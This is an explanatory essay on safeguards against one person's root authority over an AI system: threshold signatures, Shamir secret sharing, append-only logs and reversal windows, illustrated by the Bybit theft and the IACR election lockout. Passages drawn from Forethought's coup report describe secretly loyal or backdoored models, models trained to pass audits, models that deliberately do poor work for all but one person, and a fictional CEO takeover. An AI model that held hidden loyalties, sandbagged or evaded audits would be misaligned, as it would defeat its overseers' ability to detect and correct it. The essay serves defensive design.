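# Limiting one person's final authority over an AI system: split keys, append-only logs, reversal windows and unchangeable parts

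## One person with final authority over an AI system

Root authority over an AI system is the power to make any change to it, including changes to the rules that limit everyone else. The name comes from the "root" account on a computer, which can read, alter or delete anything on the machine and control what other accounts may do. In many AI systems, one person ultimately holds this power. This root holder is usually the head of the company that runs the system, but is sometimes an official or an engineer whom nobody thinks of as powerful. Engineers can limit the root holder's power in four ways: splitting the key that authorises changes among several people, keeping a log that nobody can rewrite undetected, allowing time to cancel or undo an order, and building some parts so that nobody can change them.

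An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model responds. A person who can alter the weights can alter the model's character. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests or give it a habit that nobody else knows about. An operator can also place written instructions before every conversation. These change the model less deeply than fine-tuning does, but they can be edited in seconds. Permissions determine which files, tools and machines the model can access and who can use it.

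Root authority also covers access to versions without safeguards, which developers keep for their own work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observed that company employees could use "helpful-only" models with few guardrails. The root holder decides who gets such a model and can take one for himself. He can also switch off the logs that record what people ask and what the system does, delete copies of the model, or shut the whole system down.

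Only some of the damage one person can do is easy to repair. An engineer can restore the system's old instructions in a minute, but nobody can reliably recall a model without safeguards once someone has copied it to an outside machine, or recreate a log that was never kept. Shutting the system down can itself do damage, but it may also be needed in an emergency. A rule that stops one person from halting the system on a whim also stops that person from halting it when it is doing harm.

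The test of root authority is what a person can bring about, alone or through orders that nobody refuses, so the list of administrators will not always show who holds it. A chief executive may have no administrator's password but have people who do as he asks. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the company head uses a secret investigation into spies as cover to get the access he still lacks. He asks a few submissive employees on the security team and the alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, to grant it. With oversight disabled, his copies of the AI retrain the company's models on corrupted data.

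### One order, five ways for it to go wrong

If the head of a company alone holds root authority over its AI system, he can order the safeguards removed for his own use and the logging switched off. Both changes take effect at once, and switching off the logging hides what he does without the safeguards.

A person with final authority who orders a version of the system without safeguards or logging may be malicious. He may want help with something the safeguards would block, and want no record of it. He may also be mistaken. Suppose the safeguards keep refusing legitimate security research, a customer is waiting, and he believes, perhaps correctly, that logging slows the system down. The version he creates will still help anyone who gets into his account, and nobody will be able to see afterwards what it did. Mistakes are presumably more common than malice, if only because people who run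 companies give many orders in a hurry.

A company head who is coerced gives the order himself, but only because someone else wants it, such as a blackmailer or a government that has threatened to prosecute him. An impersonator can act without him, by stealing his credentials or by phoning the engineer on duty with a copy of his voice. People arguing about whether a particular leader deserves trust can easily forget that good character doesn't protect against either threat.

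Death or absence causes the opposite problem, because a necessary order never arrives. For example, someone else may have removed the safeguards, and only the company head has the password to restore them, but he is dead or in a coma. Making orders harder to give doesn't solve this problem and may worsen it. Giving a deputy a spare key would help, but then two people could each act alone, and an attacker could deceive or threaten either of them.

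A machine that receives the order cannot tell most of these cases apart. Whether the person with authority is malicious, mistaken or coerced, the order is genuine and comes with the right credentials, and an order from a competent thief looks the same. Better identity checks help only against the thief.

### The most senior insider

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar studied the largest-scale malicious case, a coup in which one person or a small group seizes control of a state. They expect the danger to come mainly from heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they describe three ways AI would add to it.

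One risk is a workforce loyal to a single leader. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If obedient AI systems replace the staff of a company, a ministry or an army, they remove that check. This can happen without a plot. In one of the report's illustrations, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The AI will then plant hidden loyalties in the next model if someone tells it to, because doing so is unethical but legal.

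A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while it works for somebody else. A company head with obedient AI researchers could have them build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, until it reached systems that an army buys. Auditors might miss it because their AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company shows them too little of the training data. According to the authors, nobody could easily have hidden such a loyalty in a prominent model in April 2025, but they expected this to change once AI did the research and few humans monitored it.

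Exclusive access is simpler, and closest to the order in the example. As models become more dangerous, companies restrict what the public and their own staff can do with them. The company head can demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, and Forethought suggests he might cite his productivity or the company's legal liability as reasons. Employees would find it hard to stop him even if they wanted to. The three parts also reinforce one another. Someone with sole use of the best research models can insert loyalties that no outsider could detect, and a secretly loyal model can do poor work for everyone except the person it is loyal to, which also gives him exclusive access.

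All three parts of the argument depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies putting such systems to work. In August 2025, on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of such a coup in the United States at 10 per cent and called the number very made up. He based it on two steps that he guessed at 40 per cent each, roughly that an executive would go through with something egregious and that the scheme would then work. Those multiply to 16 per cent, and he wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company head and a head of state are separate routes. But he also said that an army would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, and that keeping all of them secretly under one person's control might prove too hard.

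The number is too uncertain to rely on. Davidson's observation about companies is more reliable. He said that, in practice, there are few effective checks on the people who run them, and he thinks it likely that these people will use their AI to gain a little more influence. His example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He said in passing, without documenting it, that Musk was altering its prompts to promote political views he liked. A coup would go much further, and the scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gets there by assuming a power-hungry company head, leaving readers to judge how dubious that assumption is. The scenario also draws heavily on Forethought's report, so it illustrates the threat but adds no independent evidence for it.

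People other than the chief executive could also insert a secret loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that he had usually thought the staff who do the last stage of training were best placed to do so, since they shape the model's values directly. They would want the testing team on their side, or at least a look at its code, so that they could train the model to pass the tests.

Forethought concludes from this that security must hold against even the most senior insiders. This requirement is unusual, because security staff ordinarily report, if indirectly, to the head of the organisation, and plan against outsiders and lower-ranking colleagues. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It replies that the leader cannot remove all of them alone, that cheap and well-argued safeguards are harder to justify removing, and that many people seize power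 only when they get an opportunity. The last point is plausible for a leader who is merely tempted, but if the leader is determined, any safeguard he can remove protects the company only from other people.

### The dispute over concentrated control

Some people think that control by one person, or a few, would be the lesser evil if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, obeyed whoever controlled it. They argue that tyrants did most of their harm out of fear of rivals, greed for scarce goods, and ignorance caused by frightened advisers who lied to them. In their view, a person with secure power and a truthful superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would lack nothing, and could make everyone else rich while giving up very little. They add that most people wish others more good than ill, and that decades of safety and honest advice would probably make such a ruler better.

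The case for one-person control also rests on the dangers of the alternative. If very many people each control an AI that can invent weapons or build a stronger AI, defence must beat attack in every field, and a single failure may be enough for catastrophe. Preventing that would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold concentrated power anyway. Rivalry would also reward the most ruthless people. Defenders of this view do not claim that one-person control is safe. One defender estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a truly horrible outcome under the individuals most likely to gain control, warns that the uncertainty is large, and would rather nobody built such a system yet.

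Opponents of giving one person final authority point to King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese atrociously in the same years. They argue that the size of his power over each group can explain the difference, while his character and personal security cannot. They also doubt that a ruler's AI would be an honest adviser, because rulers have generally wanted agreement and a ruler who can choose his AI will choose one that agrees. They respond to the dangers of wide access by arguing that defences improve along with attacks. For example, other people's AI can design a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone.

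The favourable view rests on a psychological prediction about a situation no human has been in, and on a pessimistic guess about weapons. The unfavourable view assumes that the past is still a good guide and that defence will keep pace in every field, which is a strong assumption. Neither view has much evidence for its most important assumption.

The favourable argument is weaker when applied to the root holder of a company's AI system, because it assumes that the person's power is secure. A company head has competitors, creditors and a board, and by the argument's own reasoning those conditions make powerful people worse. The argument also addresses only character, and even a very good person can misread a situation or have a password stolen. Its defenders grant that a small cooperative group would keep most of the advantages while lowering the risk that an exceptionally bad person ends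 up in full control. Requiring three people out of five to agree creates such a group.

### How a machine recognises an order

Every control on the root holder depends on an enforcement point, the hardware or software that checks whether an order is authorised and then carries it out or rejects it. The enforcement point relies on a few standard cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A public procedure computes it from a file of any size, from a one-line order to the full weights of a model, and the result has a fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Anyone who holds a model's hash can check later whether the model has changed. The hash does not show who changed it or why, and it is useless if the person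 who altered the model could also replace the stored hash.

A digital signature ties an order to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. Computing the private key from the public one is impractical. To sign, a program computes the hash of the order and combines it with the private key. The enforcement point uses the public key to confirm that someone used the private key to sign this exact text. If someone changes "remove the safeguards for one day" to "remove the safeguards", the check fails. A careful design also includes a serial number and a date in the signed text, since otherwise a thief could reuse a genuine order from last year.

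An intruder can copy a private key stored on an ordinary computer. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that generates the key, stores it and signs with it internally, so in normal use the key never leaves the device. Many models erase the key if someone forces the case open. These protections make the key hard to copy, but they do not prevent misuse of the device, which signs whatever an authorised user sends it, including a text that malicious software has swapped for the one on the user's screen.

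With these tools and one private key, the company head can sign an order that passes every test. The signature proves that his key was used to sign the text, but not what his motives were, whether his judgement was sound or whether someone was pressuring him.

### Four controls

Now suppose the company names five key holders, and the enforcement point accepts an order of this kind only when three of them agree. The company head can still write the order, but the split key prevents him, or a thief who has only his credentials, from carrying it out alone. Because any three key holders are enough, the company can still act when one or two are ill or dead. The weakness of a split key is that three people can be wrong together or want the same bad thing.

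Other people can add entries to an append-only log and can detect any removal or alteration of an old one, so even an order to switch off logging is recorded. By the time somebody reads the entry, though, the company head may have had a model without safeguards for a week. A reversal window deals with part of that delay by giving people a fixed period to cancel an order before it takes effect, or to undo it afterward. Undoing works well for a change of instructions but hardly at all for a model that he has already copied elsewhere, so an order to remove safeguards should take effect only after the window has passed.

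An immutable component is a part of the system that nobody, including the root holder, can change by any route the system provides. If the company has built its logging this way, the half of the order that switches off the log fails even when all five key holders sign it. The key holders would also be unable to replace the logging if it turned out to contain a serious fault.

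## Splitting a key so that several people must act together

If three of five key holders must agree before anyone removes the AI system's safeguards, the company could lock its signing key in a cabinet with several padlocks. For every pair of key holders, the cabinet needs a lock that neither can open but each of the other three can. Five people form ten pairs, so the cabinet needs ten locks, and each person carries six keys. This becomes impractical for larger groups. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a textbook puzzle in which six of eleven scientists must be present to open a cabinet. That requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. He replaced the locks with a polynomial, and each scientist's keys with one number no longer than the secret.

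### The key as a point on a curve

To split a key among n people so that any m of them can recover it, a program picks a random polynomial of degree m − 1 whose constant term, its value at x = 0, is the key. Key holder 1 receives the value at x = 1, key holder 2 the value at x = 2, and so on. This works because, in general, m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. For example, two points determine a straight line, and three determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx².

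The program works modulo a prime number, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 17 and the key 11, a 3-of-5 split might use

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

where the program drew the 3 and the 5 at random. At x = 1 the polynomial gives 19, which leaves 2. The shares of the five key holders are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

Any three people can recover the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on who takes part. To find the weight of person i, take each other participant j, divide j by j − i, and multiply the answers together. For key holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the key is

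3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11

Key holders 2, 4 and 5 have different weights (9, 12 and 14 modulo 17) but get the same result: 9·3 + 12·1 + 14·15 = 249, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

Now suppose key holders 1 and 2 meet in secret. If they call the missing third share y, the key is 3·2 − 3·3 + y, or y − 3. Since y is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so is the key. For example, the curves 5 + 12x + 2x² and 11x + 8x² both pass through their two shares, but the first would make the key 5 and the second would make it 0. The two conspirators know no more about the key than an outsider with no shares, and computing power does not help them.

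This depends on the modulus. Without it, key holder 2's share would be 11 + 6 + 20 = 37. The last two terms are even whatever coefficients the program draws, so she would know from her odd share that the key is odd. Real systems use a prime far larger than 17, often one close to 2²⁵², because anyone could try all 17 possible keys in this example.

A 3-of-5 split tolerates loss and theft at the same time. If a fire destroys two shares and a thief reads two of the remaining three, the company can still recover its key, but the thief cannot. Shamir also pointed out that shares can be distributed unevenly. If a company's president receives three values of the polynomial and ordinary executives receive one each, the president can sign alone. A company head could quietly arrange this for himself while everyone still described the system as 3-of-5.

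### When the pieces come together

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key on it. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and later destroys its copy. Shamir argued that the device needs no protection against inspection, since it contains no secret information of its own. It does need protection against alteration, because it briefly holds the whole key in memory, and anyone who can read that memory has root authority alone.

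The company head in the example could get the whole key without asking for anything suspicious. He could wait until three key holders sign a routine update on a machine that his own staff maintain, and have the machine keep a copy of the rebuilt key. Months later, without involving the key holders, he could use the copy to sign the order to remove the safeguards. The enforcement point would accept the signature as valid, and the key holders would still believe that their shares were required.

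Rebuilding the key inside a hardware security module makes this harder, but it requires trusting whoever set up the module. Reassembly is easier to justify for a backup that the company expects to open once in ten years than for a key it uses every week.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature avoids the problem because the key is never assembled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's request for designs, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), describes the general idea as a joint computation that does the work of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm without combining the private key in any one place. Schnorr signatures are among the easiest to produce this way because they use the key in only one multiplication and one addition.

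A Schnorr signature starts from a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is quick, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the result back to the number. The private key is a number s and the public key is s·G. To sign an order, a program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number r, called a nonce because it must never serve twice, and computes R = r·G.
2. It hashes R, the public key and the text of the order together to get a number c, the challenge.
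3. It computes z = r + c·s, and publishes R and z as the signature.

The enforcement point computes c itself and checks that z·G equals R + c·(public key). Someone without s cannot produce a z that passes this check.

Since s is a weighted sum of shares, the key holders can compute c·s in separate parts. With the shares from the example and a challenge of c = 4, key holder 1 multiplies her share by her weight and by the challenge to get 2·3·4 = 24, which leaves 7 modulo 17. Key holders 2 and 3 get 15 and 5 in the same way. The three parts add up to 27, which leaves 10. This matches c·s, since 4·11 = 44 also leaves 10, and the key holders get this result without anyone computing s = 11.

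Key holder 1 can't send her 7 as it is, because everyone knows her weight and the challenge and could divide them out to find her share. Each key holder therefore adds a nonce first. With nonces of 6, 9 and 1, they send 13, 7 and 6, which add up to 26 and leave 9 when divided by 17. A single signer with the whole key and the nonce 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 would have computed 16 + 44 = 60, which also leaves 9.

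FROST is one such protocol. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), which the Internet Research Task Force published in June 2024 as an informational document, not a standard. A coordinator, a program that holds no secrets, passes messages between the signers.

In round one, each participating key holder's device draws two nonces, multiplies G by each, and sends the two resulting points to the coordinator. These points commit the device to its nonces without revealing them.

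In round two, the coordinator sends every device the text of the order and the full list of commitments. Each device checks that its own commitments are on the list. It then computes the challenge and a second hash, the binding factor, from the order, the group's public key, the whole list and the signer's own number. Its partial signature is

first nonce + (second nonce × binding factor) + (weight × share × challenge)

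The device sends this number back and deletes both nonces. If it reused them, other participants could work out the key. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the result against the public key before releasing it.

The binding factor prevents an attack that worked on earlier designs. An attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine their partial signatures into a valid signature on a text that nobody had approved. In FROST, a partial signature works only for the text and the group of signers it was made for.

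Connolly and colleagues claim that a dishonest coordinator, even with two corrupt key holders in a 3-of-5 group, cannot forge a signature. They do not claim that the group can always finish signing, since one participant who sends a malformed number or stops answering ruins the attempt. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a bad number, and the company then starts again with a different three. Restarting this way suits a rule that no single refusal should block an order, but it also lets whoever runs the coordinator choose whom to ask. If the company head's office runs it, the head can approach the five key holders one by one until two or three agree, and the others may never hear that he asked.

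### Who makes the key

Splitting a key protects it only if nobody already has a full copy. The simplest way to create shares uses a dealer, a person or machine that generates the key, computes the shares and hands them out. The dealer has to delete everything afterwards, and no one can verify that it did. A dealer who keeps the polynomial can sign alone or compute extra shares for private use. If the company head's engineers run the dealer, the company head is still a sole root holder.

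A dealer can also cheat by handing out shares that do not all come from the same polynomial, leaving the company to find out in an emergency that its key holders cannot sign. Connolly and colleagues include a check against this that the cryptographer Paul Feldman published in 1987. The dealer publishes each coefficient of the polynomial in a disguised form, and each key holder tests her share against them.

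A small example uses powers of 64 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. To disguise the coefficients 11, 3 and 5, the dealer publishes 64¹¹ = 14, 64³ = 9 and 64⁵ = 93. Key holder 2 has the share 3, so she computes 64³ = 9. She then evaluates the polynomial at x = 2 in disguised form by computing 14 × 9² × 93⁴, which also equals 9 modulo 103. If the dealer had given her 4 instead, she would have computed 64⁴ = 61 and seen the mismatch. With numbers this small, anyone could find 11 by trying every power, but nobody can do so at the sizes used in practice. The five key holders must also check that they all received the same published numbers, since a dealer could otherwise give each person a different set that fits that person's share.

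Feldman's check exposes a dealer who hands out bad shares, but a dealer who hands out good shares can still keep the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the five key holders picks a random polynomial, gives everyone one point on it, and publishes the disguised coefficients. Everyone checks the points they receive and adds them up. The sum of five polynomials is another polynomial of the same degree, so each total is a share of a key that equals the sum of the five constant terms. If those terms were 4, 9, 0, 12 and 3, their sum would be 28, which is 11 modulo 17, so the key would be 11. Nobody knows the key, and nobody can predict it as long as one participant chose honestly at random. In careful versions, everyone commits to a choice before seeing anyone else's, because the last person to choose could otherwise steer the total.

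### Counting separate signatures

A simpler way to require three of five people is for each key holder to have her own ordinary key pair. The enforcement point stores all five public keys and acts on an order only when it finds valid signatures from three different key holders on the same text. There is no shared key to split, distribute or rebuild.

This requires the enforcement point to store five public keys instead of one and verify three signatures per order, and somebody must update its list whenever a key holder changes. A FROST signature, by contrast, passes the same test as a single person's. Existing software for Ed25519 and Ed448, two widely used signature types, accepts signatures from two of the FROST versions in RFC 9591 without modification. This helps when the enforcement point is a chip or a cloud service that accepts only one key.

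Separate signatures show who signed, whereas a FROST signature looks the same whichever three people made it, so the company has to rely on the coordinator's records to learn who signed. Without those records, tracing a treacherous signer requires a specially designed scheme. Separate signatures are also easier for the key holders, who can sign on different days, use devices from different makers, and avoid a protocol in which reusing a nonce reveals the key.

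Threshold signatures are attractive on blockchains, which charge for every byte and every computation. An AI company that removes safeguards a few times a year has no need to save a few kilobytes. Unless its hardware accepts only one key, separate signatures seem better for authorizing these removals, because they are simpler and require the three approvers to identify themselves.

### The state of the standards

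A company that wants to use threshold signatures has few official documents to consult. NIST published Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes in January 2026, after public drafts in 2023 and 2025. The call covers schemes for algorithms that NIST has already standardised and for others that it has not. A threshold signature for a standardised algorithm must pass that algorithm's ordinary verification procedure, as FROST's does. The call puts key generation in a separate category.

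NIST is collecting reference material. In *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, the introductory talk at a January 2026 workshop, Brandão (2026) said the process was "not a competition for selection of a standard" and expected a report in about 2027. Teams must first submit a preview of their plans. According to NIST, the first round of previews drew 26 writeups from 23 teams, the second drew 10 from 10 teams, and the third, with talks on four days between 30 September and 13 October 2026, drew 24 from 21 teams. Complete packages, with code and measurements, were originally due by 19 October, but NIST now says it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks.

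Much of this work concerns quantum computers. A large enough one could compute a Schnorr private key from the public key, and Connolly and colleagues say that FROST does not aim to resist this. The standard replacement, ML-DSA, is harder to split among several signers. An ML-DSA signer computes a candidate signature, tests whether its size would leak something about the key, and starts again if it would. A group has to run that test jointly without any member learning what the rejected candidates contained.

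In the first round, three teams (Mithril, Quorus and SplitForge) proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, and a fourth, TALUS, did so in the second. Mithril and TALUS reported patents or pending patents that may apply. Other teams are working on hash-based signatures, FALCON (which the agency plans to standardise) and new signatures designed for groups from the start. None of this work has been through the public analysis that the call is meant to begin.

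The company in the example can wait for the results. A quantum computer built later cannot change which orders the enforcement point accepted in 2026, so the company only needs to change the key before such a machine exists. It cannot wait if it has built a public key into hardware and has no way to replace it. A company that counts separate signatures can have each key holder use ordinary ML-DSA today.

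### What the signers of the Bybit transfer approved

Whichever method the company uses, a signature covers only the bytes of an order, which may not match what the key holder meant to approve. Connolly and colleagues let each application decide which messages are acceptable, and recommend that devices check each message before signing it.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although at least three people had to approve every transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) for the security firm NCC Group, gives that figure, which includes 401,347 units of the currency ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) rounds the loss to $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps separate from its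 daily business. A program on the Ethereum blockchain enforced the approval rule by counting separate signatures, and it counted them correctly.

The thieves targeted the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, another company's product, to propose transfers and collect approvals. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported interim findings from the security firm Sygnia that hackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert a script into the page. A second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions, according to DL News.

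Rivas and colleagues examined the script and found that it did nothing for customers other than Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the script saved a copy of the genuine transaction and sent a different one to the signer's device in its place. Once the device had signed, the script displayed the genuine transaction again but kept the signature on the false one. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* recounts that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in a livestream two hours after the theft that he had signed last and that everyone had seen the correct address on the screen. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's files two minutes after the theft, but copies survived in browser caches.

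The false transaction changed which program controlled Bybit's wallet, but moved no money. The wallet kept the address of the program containing its rules in the first slot of its storage. The signers had approved an instruction that let outside code write to that storage. The code's function was named "transfer", as it would be in a payment, but it replaced the stored address with that of a program the thieves controlled. The wallet then no longer required three signatures, and the thieves emptied it. In the terms used for AI systems, the three signers had handed over root authority while thinking they were approving a routine payment.

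Requiring more signers would not have helped Bybit if they had all looked at the same altered page, because they would presumably all have signed. Three approvals are safer than one only if the three people have separate ways of checking what they are approving.

### Independent displays and plain orders

The signers had other screens. Many hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key, have their own display, which an altered web page cannot change. It is unclear what Bybit's signers saw there. Rivas and colleagues displayed both transactions on common wallet software and on one hardware model, and found them easy to confuse. Both appeared as long strings of characters, and one had a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation. Even a signer who knew what the 1 meant might have approved it, because Bybit had legitimately used the same type of operation in January. Some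 devices cannot show a transaction's contents and ask the user to sign without seeing them.

They mainly recommend limiting what an order can do. Bybit only needed to move funds, but its wallet could run arbitrary outside code, and a small screen can't show what arbitrary code will do. A wallet limited to transfers could have shown each signer the amount and destination. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies before it goes through, and advise designers to assume that people will sign without reading.

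The AI system's enforcement point should therefore accept only a short list of orders with fixed fields. An order about safeguards would give the hash of the model, the safeguards to remove, the accounts that may use the result, and an end date. Each key holder's device would build its display from the exact bytes it is about to sign, so a request that the company head's office describes as "apply configuration 212" would appear as the removal of all safeguards for one named account with no end date. Switching off the logging should require a separate order, so that nobody approves it as a detail of an order about safeguards. The devices should not all get their software from the same team, because one corrupted update could then deceive all five key holders.

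Plain statements of what is being approved work well for changes to permissions and logging, but badly for new weights. A device can show a retrained model's hash, which identifies the file the key holders are approving but doesn't show how the model behaves. To judge its behavior, they need test results from someone who has examined the file with that hash and whom the company head does not direct.

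Suppose the company head is one of the five key holders. If he dies, the other four can restore missing safeguards. A thief or blackmailer who gets his approval still needs two more approvals. If he wrongly believes the order is needed, he has to explain it to two colleagues, one of whom may know a narrower way to stop the safeguards from blocking the security research. If he is malicious, he still needs only two colleagues, and he can give them the same explanation.

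## Which decisions need several people, and how many

If a persuasive company head might win over two colleagues, the company could require all five key holders to sign. That would make his task much harder, but a single death or lost key would then prevent anyone from changing the AI system. Every m-of-n rule balances the risk that m people will approve an order they should refuse against the risk that the company cannot find m people to sign an order it needs.

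### What each rule risks

Suppose each key holder has the same probability p of being corrupt, which here means willing to sign a bad order for any reason, including fear or an honest mistake. If one person's corruption has no bearing on another's, the probability that exactly k of n key holders are corrupt is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Misuse is possible when at least m are corrupt, so its probability is the sum of this expression for every k from m to n.

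Paralysis sets in when n − m + 1 key holders are unavailable, since only m − 1 remain. If each is unavailable with probability q, the probability of paralysis is the sum of

C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from n − m + 1 to n.

In a 3-of-5 group with p = 0.1, there are ten possible trios, so the probability that exactly three people are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. The five possible groups of four add 0.00045, and the case where all five are corrupt adds 0.00001. The probability that at least three are corrupt is therefore 0.00856, or about 1 in 117. Paralysis also takes three people, so with q = 0.1 it has the same probability. The other rules compare as follows.

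| Rule | Misuse (p = 0.1) | Paralysis (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One root holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 1-of-5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.081 | 0.00046 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00046 | 0.081 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders makes both misuse and being unable to act more than ten times rarer than with a single root holder. Requiring all five almost eliminates misuse, but leaves the company unable to act four times in ten.

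Corrupt key holders can sign a bad order or refuse to sign a good one. To withstand t corrupt members in either case, a group must require at least t + 1 signatures (m) and have at least m honest members. It therefore needs at least 2t + 1 key holders, so 3-of-5 is the smallest rule that withstands two corrupt members.

The table assumes that everyone has the same 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, which makes the rules easy to compare, but in this example the company head is already known to want the order. If he holds one of the five keys, he needs only two of the other four holders, and the chance that at least two of them are corrupt is 0.052. If he holds no key, he needs three of five, and the chance falls to 0.0086. A company mainly worried about its head should therefore give the fifth key to somebody else, though the head can still propose orders and argue for them.

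### The election that nobody could count

In 2025 a 3-of-3 rule locked the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers, out of its own election for three directors and four officers. The IACR's election page named a committee of three to run the vote using Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Each member acted as a trustee and held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reproduced the association's explanation that it required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* commented that the cryptographers seemed to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

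Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The public election page showed that his part was missing, but nobody could replace it, because the encryption was designed so that two trustees could not decrypt the votes, whether or not they were honest. The association cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list. Yung resigned as a trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, the association's president. The association also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

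Even careful trustees will sometimes lose a key. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a 3-of-3 election fails about 3 per cent of the time and a 2-of-3 election about 0.03 per cent. But two trustees can now collude, which the association originally wanted to make impossible. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed this out, and one proposed 3-of-5. That seems the better repair, since it would still take three people to collude and the election could survive the loss of two keys. The association would have to find two additional reliable trustees, though, and Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) warned that human trustees in elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

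The association lost only about a month because its members could vote again. An AI company may not recover as easily if its enforcement point accepts orders only under one key and too many shares of that key are lost. It should detect lost shares early, for instance by having every key holder sign a harmless test message each month.

### Failures that arrive together

The probabilities in the table are correct only if the key holders fail independently. Now add a 2 per cent chance of one event that corrupts all five, such as a false security warning that everyone believes or a government threat against the whole group. The probability of misuse under 3-of-5 becomes

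0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 = 0.028

which is more than three times the original figure. Adding people hardly helps. A 5-of-9 rule would cut the independent part of the risk to 0.0009, but the total would still be 0.021, and no number of key holders can bring it below 0.02. Halving the chance of the shared event while keeping the same five people gives 0.018. Independence matters more than headcount, as Bybit's signers found when they all relied on the same altered web page.

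This is a reason for the AI company not to choose five executives who report to its head, own company shares and get their information from the same head of security. Key holders with different employers, legal advisers and devices are harder to recruit and slower to consult, but a single threat or lie is less likely to reach them all. A shared cause can also leave too few key holders available to act, for example if three of them are on the same flight.

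Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and studies of this practice show how independent two honest people are. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and the checks influenced in this way did not significantly reduce errors. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. If the second checker had independently caught even half of the errors the first missed, the rate would have been about 1.5.

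Key holders are open to the same influence. Telling the third person that two colleagues have already signed is an effective way to persuade them, but it gives them no new information about whether removing the safeguards is wise. Each key holder should read the order and the evidence before learning what the others decided. This is easy to arrange with separate signatures, because each device can send its answer directly to the enforcement point, which hides the answers until everyone has replied or a deadline has passed.

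### One person to stop, several to expand

How many people at a company should sign an order depends on how much damage a wrong order would do and how much a late one would do.

| Order | If someone gives it wrongly | If it comes too late | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the system, or restore approved safeguards | The company loses service for a while | Harm continues | 1 of 5 |
| Restart the system after a halt | Harm resumes | The service stays down | 3 of 5 |
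| Remove safeguards or widen permissions | Someone may copy an unrestricted model | Work waits | 3 of 5 |
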